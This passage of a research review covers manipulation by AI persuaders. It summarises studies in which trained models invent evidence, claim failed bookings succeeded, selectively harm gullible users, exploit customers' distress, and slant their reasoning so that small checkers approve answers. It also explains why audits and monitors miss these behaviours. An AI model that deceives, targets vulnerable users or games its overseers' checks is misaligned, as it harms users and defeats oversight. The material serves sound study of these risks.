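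Stock and colleagues proposed to teach machines which tactics people accept and let them act on that knowledge. The result counts against the second part of the proposal. The knowledge would be useful, but rewarding a system for results gives it no incentive to use it. Developers have to make the knowledge affect the system's behavior, for example by subtracting reward for tactics that people reject, or by making the system check each claim and delete those that fail. The second method would depend on how well the system can identify false claims, so training it to detect fabrications might be worthwhile after all.

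This result also qualifies the view that a persuasive goal leads to manipulation. The outcome-only reward did lead to manipulation, but the penalty undid much of it. The goal was the same in both cases, so the damage came from rewarding the goal without penalizing the means used to reach it.

### One model as juror and judge

Qwen3.5-35B served as the juror, classified tactics as unacceptable for the penalty, and measured the results afterwards. As with the charity's chatbot, the prosecutor may learn to use unacceptable tactics that this model fails to detect, which would make the measured rate of such tactics fall faster than the real rate.

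Two checks reduce this worry but don't remove it. In the first, doctoral students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on the scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, far better than the 0.15 that Akbulut and colleagues found for their judge on difficult cases, presumably because a numbered list of evidence makes a fabrication easy to verify. But seeing the judge's verdicts first may have made the students more likely to agree. The sample also included no models trained without a penalty, and it included penalised models only at step 100, halfway through their training.

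In the second check, Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, and found a similar trade-off between persuasion and unacceptable tactics. The prosecutors had therefore learned more than the quirks of one juror. Replacing the judge as well would have been a stronger test.

The prosecutors were also small models by current standards. Qwen3-14B, the largest that Wei and colleagues trained, behaved much like the others, but leading models are far larger and may follow written rules more reliably, or invent things that are harder to catch. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent the problem, though. Wei and colleagues cite Andon Labs, which has AI models run simulated businesses and reported that Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Small models also matter because almost anyone can afford to train them. One of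 El and Zou's training runs took an hour or two on a single high-end chip.

### Penalising false beliefs instead of tactics

A penalty for listed tactics misses whatever the list leaves out. The alternative is to look at what the persuadee ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure this with a score they call belief misalignment:

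score = (errors after − errors before) / number of messages

In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house that has or lacks five features, such as a garage and a quiet street. If the buyer starts wrong about two features and is wrong about four after the seller's four messages, the score is (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. If the four messages correct both mistakes instead, the score is −0.5.

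The belief score can detect a half-truth. In one conversation about a new charity, the fundraiser talked enthusiastically about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoided the charity's weak points. The donor finished the conversation wrongly believing that the charity had already helped 100 children. A judge that looked for deceptive messages found none, but the belief score was high. Across 60 conversations that people rated for deceptiveness, the belief score correlated more strongly with their ratings (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61).

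Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score to train Llama-3.1-8B in the role of the seller. The most successful version scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of the model, and they report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception. The improvement is large, but the figure does not mean 77.6% fewer deceptions, because they rescaled the scores, which could originally be negative, to run from 0 to 1.

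The researchers say that the seller's improvement in honesty came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but its task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Some aspect of the training other than honesty may have caused the drop, because a version trained only to succeed at the task, with a different method, also scored 0.40. The experiment shows that a reward can make a model mislead people less, but it doesn't reliably show how much task performance is lost as a result.

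Clean examples did better here than in the Old Bailey trials. A model that imitated a filtered set of conversations scored 0.25 on belief misalignment and kept a task score of 0.52. The two results are compatible, because this model had no later training on an outcome-only reward to weaken the examples' effect. A charity that wants a reasonably honest chatbot might do well to train it only on good conversations.

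Telling models to be truthful had mixed effects. Gemma-2-27B's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B became more misleading, with its score rising from 0.67 to 0.75. It is unclear why an instruction to be honest would have this effect, and the result may be noise, but designers have little reason to rely on the instruction alone.

A penalty on false beliefs requires someone to know the truth about every relevant feature and to estimate what the persuadee believes. That is feasible for a house with five features, but not for the question of whether the state should compel vaccination. The penalty also does not cover tactics that work without causing a false belief. A seller could shame a buyer into a viewing and still score well if the buyer left with accurate beliefs about the garage. Using both kinds of penalty would work better than using either alone.

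### Refusing a task and choosing a tactic

Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues tested whether models that are good at refusing are also careful about tactics, using eight models, most of them from 2024. They wrote 472 persuasion tasks with unethical goals, such as financial scams, and 100 with neutral ones. GPT-4o played the person being persuaded. A judge scored each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

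Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more unethical tasks than any other model tested, but used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Comparing the models' scores isn't quite fair, because each score covers only the tasks that model accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, though human checkers found its assessments 92.6% accurate. The result still makes sense, because a model that has learned to refuse scams has learned to judge the action being urged rather than the words used to urge it.

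The neutral tasks are more troubling for ordinary businesses, because a model has no reason to refuse them. When Liu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the persuadee's weaknesses, its average score for guilt-tripping on these tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28, and its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77. Llama-3.1-8B's score for such appeals more than doubled, from 0.47 to 1.07. Nobody had asked either model to exploit the weaknesses. A company that stores customers' anxieties in their profiles, perhaps so that its chatbot can be considerate, may end up with a chatbot that uses those anxieties to manipulate them.

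Pressure had a smaller effect. When the instructions for GPT-4o mentioned deadlines or penalties for failure, its average score across the 15 tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29. Telling the model it would benefit from success barely changed the score. A reward in training is a much stronger form of pressure than words in a prompt.

Safeguards that screen requests only by subject have the same weakness. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data. Yet training on social media had produced the largest rise in invented figures in their main experiment.

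## What can stay hidden from designers and users

Designers may not know which tactics their system uses on which people, and they can't penalise a tactic that nobody has noticed. Users may not know the system's goal or whose interests it serves, so they may be unable to allow for that goal when judging its messages. Often nobody knows why a system chose one message over another, even when it writes out its reasoning.

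### Misbehaviour with one user in fifty

Training can teach a model to use unacceptable tactics on a few people and treat everyone else well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. They rewarded it for winning the approval of simulated users, each played by a second language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. They used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

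They chose four settings in which approval and good behaviour can come apart:

- A user with a harmful habit wants encouragement to continue.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Within a few rounds of training, and without being told to, the model began to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out risks, and agree with extreme opinions.

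At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a habit. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in that setting into two groups. Susceptible users, whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit, while the others gave high ratings for good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest good advice.

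An average over all users would hardly register this. If a chatbot behaves badly with every susceptible user and with nobody else, its overall rate of bad behaviour is

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 0% = 2%

A chatbot that harms only susceptible users can have the same overall rate of harmful conversations as one that slips at random in one conversation out of fifty, but the second is much safer for those users. At that rate, someone who read 50 random transcripts would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. An automatic judge might not help much either. If it caught every harmful conversation but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 6.9% of all conversations, compared with 5% if none were harmful. A busy team could easily attribute that increase to a change in what users were asking about.

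The model could identify susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, their notes differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to use that to tell them apart. In another, the conversations began identically, so the model had to infer the type of user as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

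### Safeguards that missed the problem or moved it

Williams and colleagues ran public tests on their trained models for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored the same as the original, probably because the tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

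The researchers then added general safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models did better on the tests but encouraged harmful habits nearly as much as before. A company that relied on the tests would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers also had another language model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched to a subtler tactic. It stopped lying about failed bookings and instead raised doubts about whether the user should book at all. The charity's chatbot in the earlier hypothetical example similarly switched from made-up statistics to half-truths. Travellers will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but they may never learn that the booking tool failed if the model talks them out of the trip.

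These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the booking tool failed every time. The largest model that Williams and colleagues trained, Gemma-2-27B, is small by current standards.

### What later work with real users adds

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing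 it a few days later.

The episode supports the warning about training on approval and relying on averages. Unlike in the 2% experiment, the change was obvious to many ordinary users. A model that behaved differently only with a small group might have stayed in service much longer.

Other companies have had the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that chatbot users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Training directly on predicted clicks would therefore reward flattery, so the engineers now use these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible training examples.

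Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data on user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-up more often than the baseline, so users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. But the users often asked for the validation or instructions they got, so these conversations aren't evidence that Claude had learned to single out susceptible people.

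### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could also hide a goal from users deliberately. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on how well this works. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening over the next eight weeks. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and each person in one of those groups then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

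The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues chose a topic that comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, yet the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. In the sixth week, when the argument had reached only a third of the covert group, the researchers began adding economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument. When it came up, the relevant sentences usually totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

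The open conversation was also longer, stayed on one subject, and took place just before participants reported their views, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weak. Another part of the study separates these factors a little. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to favour social media with half of them.

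| What participants received | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, whole group | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people the argument reached | 0.068 |
| Covertly slanted conversation about social media | 0.168 |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 |

The topics differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a hidden slant had a larger effect when people were already discussing the subject, and some of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

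People also partly noticed the covert campaign. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased than the control group did and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. They knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

### Advisers with something to sell

A company has far more opportunity to pursue a hidden goal when a user asks its AI for advice about the choice it wants to influence. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people AI advisers for imaginary financial or emotional decisions. In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in 42% of cases when the adviser had a hidden objective, compared with 13% when it was neutral. In the financial scenarios, they did so in just over 60% of cases,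 compared with 28% or 36% (the paper gives both) with the neutral adviser. Giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics made little difference to these rates. More than 85% of people whose adviser had a hidden objective but no list of tactics still called it helpful.

A business can use a single sentence to give a chatbot a goal that customers don't see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise fictional customers, first without a goal and then with an instruction to promote the option that the model had not recommended. In one example, a customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without a goal, the model in this example recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

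Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. These models exploited vulnerable people without being trained on customers' reactions, which adds to the findings from training on user approval. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting the business's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can evidently prevent this behaviour. The newest Gemini model in the comparison used distress and money troubles more readily than most of the others, so a newer model isn't always safer.

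### Predicting how far people will move

If a user doesn't know a chatbot's goal, someone else might hope to judge its influence from the transcript. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as to promote risky investments or make the user more dependent on it. In others, it had a benign hidden incentive or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

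The results of most existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief shift. The exception, a general persuasiveness rating from Liu and colleagues, had a correlation of only 0.14. The methods may still be good at identifying tactics, which is what they were designed for.

Language models that read the whole conversation predicted the shift somewhat better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Even the best correlation accounts for only about 21% of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). That model's typical error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 22 for predicting the average shift for everyone, so the transcripts helped only a little. Adding participants' personality scores and backgrounds made no consistent difference.

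### Why a small effect doesn't settle the matter

The field experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily sway an election by slipping brief political remarks into ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that, to have more effect, the company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and people would be more likely to notice. Anyone who judges persuasion only by its results should find the covert campaign much less worrying than the open conversation.

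But a small effect doesn't answer Susser and colleagues, who object to hidden influence itself. A doctor who secretly takes money to recommend a drug wrongs her patients even if few of them follow the recommendation. They came to her for advice on the understanding that she was acting for them.

A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of users moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved at all, the average would be 0.02 × 1.7 = 0.034, the same figure as in the experiment. The average can't rule this out, but there is no evidence that it happened, and most of the differences that Velez and colleagues found between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance.

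Even an effect this small could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues accept. Their participants had also agreed to take part in a study, unlike users of a commercial chatbot.

### Reasons that sound good

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer can present manipulation as help, so a designer who reads it may miss the manipulation. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private before replying to users with harmful habits. The reasoning sometimes revealed a willingness to manipulate or deceive, but it almost always presented the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even in cases the researchers had designed to make that justification as hard as possible. The models had not written out any reasoning during training, so rewarding their replies had apparently changed how they justified those replies.

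Howe and Carroll (2025) studied this more systematically in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small model to prefer one kind of answer, such as choosing a quick payoff over a larger, later one, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what it had learned to do. They call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. It appeared in all five of their settings, including those unrelated to safety.

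Researchers often worry that a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning is a separate problem, because even a faithful record can mislead a reader if the reasoning was slanted from the start.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automatic checker. Howe and Carroll used a second small model to check whether answers complied with the principles. It sometimes correctly rejected an answer shown alone but approved the same answer when the reasoning was included. This became more common as training went on. A more capable checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases. Written reasoning is therefore still worth reading, but companies often use small checkers to save time and money. It would be sensible to have the checker assess the answer alone first, then recheck it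 if adding the reasoning changes the verdict.

A plan to deceive in a system's reasoning is a strong warning to its designer, but reasoning that looks innocent is only weak reassurance. In the Old Bailey experiment, the prosecutor ruled out false claims in its private reasoning just before inventing a letter.

### Results by subgroup

Designers can compare how often a system uses a tactic on different groups of users. In the 2% example, the rate is 100% in one group and zero in the other, so comparing those two groups would make the problem obvious. But designers have to choose which groups to compare, and few would think of comparing people by favourite colour. If a company instead tested a hundred arbitrary groupings at the usual 5% significance threshold, it would get about five false alarms.

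Studying small groups also takes a lot of data. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a sample of 3,000 would contain only about ten with such signs.

Jiang and colleagues reduced both difficulties by writing pairs of messages that differed in one sentence. One customer says "Money is extremely tight for me right now", for example, and the other says that money is not an issue. The researchers then calculated how much more the business's goal led a model to exploit the vulnerable customer's situation:

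targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Targeting measures how much more a goal increases a model's use of a vulnerable customer's situation to persuade them than its use of another customer's situation. Suppose that giving the model a goal raises the share of replies that do this from 2% to 20% for the vulnerable customer and from 1% to 9% for the other customer. Targeting is then 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Across nine openly available models, targeting was 10.4 points for money troubles and 6.7 for distress. For customers who said they knew little about the subject, it was −3.4, meaning that the goal pushed models toward exploiting lack of knowledge less than toward exploiting its opposite.

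A designer can run this test before release without putting anyone at risk, but it covers only the vulnerabilities someone thought to include. Jiang and colleagues used single replies to invented customers, so a system that works out who is susceptible over several messages could pass the test.

### Tests with real people

Only tests with people can show whether a tactic changes what they believe or do. Google reported early results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues when it released Gemini 3 Pro, so a large developer can run such tests routinely. Satisfaction surveys can't replace these tests, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o and the popularity of advisers with hidden objectives show.

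Researchers can also test whether people notice the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a fifth of the products were secretly sponsored. The researchers asked whether participants had detected any persuasion, then told them about the sponsorship and let them choose again. If many people change their choice once they know, the hidden goal probably influenced them.

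The main weakness of such tests is that they often leave out the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose health might make the experiment distressing, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects and explained the deception afterwards. These precautions are proper, but they mean a system could do well with resilient volunteers and still harm the most vulnerable users. Most tests are also too short to detect tactics that develop over months.

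### Audits of conversations

Audits can cover what happens after release, including conversations with people who could not ethically take part in an experiment. They can also come from outside the company, such as from a consumer body or a browser tool that warns users. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors send a chatbot the same questions at intervals and check whether its replies become more political.

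Recognising exploitation in a transcript is harder. Jiang and colleagues trained small programs to tell sales pitches that exploited a customer's situation from those that didn't. The best program was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models used as judges were right at most 62% of the time. Even the best program would raise many false alarms if exploitation were rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 sales pitches are exploitative and the program is 83% accurate on both kinds. It would catch 83 exploitative pitches and wrongly flag 323 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

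The programs also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because a sympathetic reply mentions the same troubles as an exploitative one. They did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training. Audits based on users' own complaints can also miss cases. Sharma and colleagues found people who had apparently acted on false beliefs the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

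An auditor who finds a manipulative reply may not be able to tell whether the business asked for it. When the model had instructions to hide its goal, Jiang and colleagues' programs could barely distinguish a pitch made on instructions from one the model had produced by itself. Given one of each from models not seen in training, the programs ranked the pair correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training them on examples of concealed goals raised this to 84%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the platforms hosting these chatbots could require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up. A register wouldn't help with tactics that a model learned without anyone asking for them.

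## What public distrust and disclosure change

Auditors can examine thousands of conversations, but someone talking to a persuasive system usually has only her own suspicion to rely on. Many people are very suspicious of these systems. In the American study by Stock and colleagues, 81% of respondents said that persuasion by machines was morally unacceptable. Yet this attitude did not predict how they judged particular messages, and people in the trolley studies judged messages from a machine in much the same way as messages from a person.

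The public's general distrust of automated persuasion could be a prejudice that designers may discount, or a reasonable response to persuaders that people can't inspect. It could also be a refusal of consent, which would matter morally whatever people's reasons.

### Prejudice, prudence or refusal

Stock and colleagues call the attitude a prejudice. The best argument for this is that the people who objected most to machines that persuade seem not to have judged any of the messages more harshly, as they should have if their objection were a real moral one. Later results are consistent with this. Sarkadi and colleagues found no significant difference in how people judged human and machine deceivers, and in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%). A designer who followed the general attitude would also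 withhold systems that people might welcome after trying them.

But the trolley scenarios gave respondents information that people rarely have. Respondents knew that five lives were in danger, what the voice on the intercom wanted, and which message was a lie. A voter talking to a campaign's chatbot may not know what is at stake, what the chatbot is meant to achieve, or whether its messages are true. She can accept a lie when she knows its purpose and still distrust machines whose purposes she doesn't know, without contradicting herself. Similarly, someone might approve of a police search in a story where the suspect is guilty and still oppose a general power to search homes.

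If that explains the distrust, far fewer than 81% should object to a machine that has to disclose its goal, backer and sources. Stock and colleagues did not ask about such a machine, but a pollster easily could.

The argument from consent holds even if the distrust is unreasonable. A patient may refuse an operation for poor reasons, or for none, and the surgeon must still respect her decision. Persuasion takes up a person's time and is meant to change her mind, so she can plausibly claim a similar say over who attempts it. On this argument, the designer would still need her consent even after proving that the machine's tactics were better than a human canvasser's.

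The argument's weakness is that a survey answer isn't a refusal. Respondents said what they found morally acceptable, including what machines do to other people, and the 81% can't refuse on behalf of the other 19%. People also don't normally need permission to argue with other adults. The argument is much stronger when a particular person has said no, so it supports asking people individually and respecting their answers.

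Asking users how they want to be persuaded may reduce compliance less than designers fear. Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos (2011) found in *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* that involving users in choosing an influence strategy could make them more likely to comply.

### What recent polls show

Recent American polls mostly ask about trust in AI in general, so they can't show whether the 81% figure has changed. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI not much or not at all. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about particular tasks a few weeks later, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 56% had little or no trust in it to make unbiased ones.

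Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49% of them used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expected AI to benefit society.

This growth slightly supports the view that the distrust is prejudice, since it evidently doesn't keep people away. But it is poor evidence that people consent to being persuaded, because someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has agreed only to get help with the spreadsheet.

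*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports the authors' May 2026 poll, which is more closely related to persuasion. Among Americans who use language models, 22% said they had felt manipulated, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers. The 22% figure could be too low, because people don't notice all manipulation, or too high, because an honest argument can also feel like pressure.

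People do distinguish between persuasion tactics. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes a survey of 1,199 Americans who judged a selection of fifteen campaign uses of AI. Respondents disapproved most strongly of deceptive uses, such as deepfakes and networks of fake supporters. They were less hostile to voter outreach, which included identifying persuadable voters and writing personalised advertisements. A blanket prejudice against machines would not easily explain this difference.

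### Whether distrust protects people

Distrust protects someone only if it changes what she does when a machine gives her bad advice. General distrust of AI may not do this, because a person can keep it and still come to trust the chatbot she uses every day. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants used the researchers' chatbot for ordinary purposes for a month before the persuasion began. During that month, their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and by the end it exceeded their trust in AI in general.

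Jones and colleagues studied how people respond to an assistant that deserves distrust. In their first experiment, 123 students each had five short conversations with GPT-4.5 about reasoning questions. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The instructions warned students that the model might be wrong and told them to think critically. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that they did not learn the correct answers.

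| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Won over in the fifth, with feedback | Won over in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Each student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to students who had no feedback. The students were somewhat aware of the problem but still followed the always-wrong assistant's advice. On a seven-point scale for how often the assistant said incorrect things, they rated it 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one.

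People's trust in the assistant started high and fell only when feedback showed that the assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to gain trust as the assistant proved reliable.

In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. Each was given a question they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It won over 42% of students in conversation, compared with 17% when it only displayed its answer. Even among students who had seen it get everything wrong, it won over 21% in conversation and 6% with a displayed answer.

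The students were also bad at working out why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 5.7 out of 7 for making mistakes and 5.9 for having instructions to mislead them, though only the second explanation was correct. This matters outside the laboratory because an adviser with a hidden goal is wrong in the direction that suits its owner, while honest mistakes may go in any direction.

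These results support the view that distrust is reasonable, but they give little reason to rely on it for protection. A person can be right to distrust machines in general without knowing which machine to distrust, or when.

### Warm and personal assistants

People may also look for the wrong warning signs. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to consider a flood-barrier project in an invented city. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for risks, decided whether to approve the sum, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

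Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an assistant that was warm, tailored, both or neither. All versions gave the same counterarguments. The warm versions also praised the participant's questions and used emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and told the participant they were doing so.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring weakened this effect by about 7 points, but the assistant with both features reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. Tailored answers were longer, and both features made answers easier to read. Once the researchers controlled for these differences, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

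Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have signalled an intention to persuade. If so, people were suspicious of the emojis rather than the arguments, and a company could avoid that suspicion by leaving the emojis out.

Style made no detectable difference to decisions. In each group, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. Some people might have switched without talking to an assistant, but the experiment had no control group to check this. The switches don't show that anyone decided badly, since the city was imaginary and neither side was right.

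People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, but were more likely to reject the budget, as the assistant had urged. This is only a correlation, and familiarity with AI terms is a rough measure of knowledge. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that informed scepticism protects people.

### Announcing the attempt

If people can't work out a machine's purpose for themselves, its owner could tell them, but people have long worried that this would ruin the persuasion. Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos found in 2011 that disclosing persuasive intent could make people less likely to comply. This helps explain why the early design principles excused designers from disclosures that would undermine a good cause.

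Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure on a chatbot. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6-terra. They understood that it was working for a campaign that promoted the policy. The model's prompt combined the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues with an instruction not to reveal its goal.

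A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card saying "AI generated" before the conversation and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot was not told which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

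Attitudes moved towards the campaign's position by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full notice. The table gives the estimated effect of each disclosure.

| Measure | Label compared with no notice | Full notice compared with label |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift (100-point scale) | +0.1 | −6.8 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (100-point scale) | +1.4 | −5.0 |
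| Conversation felt manipulative (7-point scale) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt (7-point scale) | −0.14 | +0.71 |

The label had no effect distinguishable from zero, and the experiment ruled out an effect on attitudes of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it told them nothing new because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

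This also limits what we can conclude about prejudice from the result, because an experiment in which everybody recognises the machine can't show how people would have reacted to the same words from a person.

The full notice reduced persuasion by about half, with estimated reductions on all 60 issues. Participants who saw it argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, but they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

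Part of that disapproval may be about the secrecy. The notice revealed that the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose, which is a good reason to think worse of the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice only as a whole and didn't isolate the effect of this detail, so a campaign that argued openly might lose less approval. The one open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues shifted people's views considerably, although it didn't begin with a notice of this kind.

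### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it as requiring companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are interacting with AI. Article 50 doesn't prescribe how the notice should look.

This duty resembles the label that made no difference. A campaign could comply with it without disclosing who is paying for the chatbot, what it is meant to achieve or how. Such a notice may be more useful where people can't tell what they are dealing with, such as a convincing voice on the telephone, but the experiment didn't cover those cases.

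The full notice is closer to the EU's rules on political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a better model for chatbots than labels about AI content.

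If companies had to write notices disclosing the intent of their persuasion systems, a dishonest company could describe a sales pitch as advice. Regulators would therefore have to compare the notices with the systems' actual instructions. People may also stop reading the notices once they have seen hundreds of them.

### Marking tactics during the conversation

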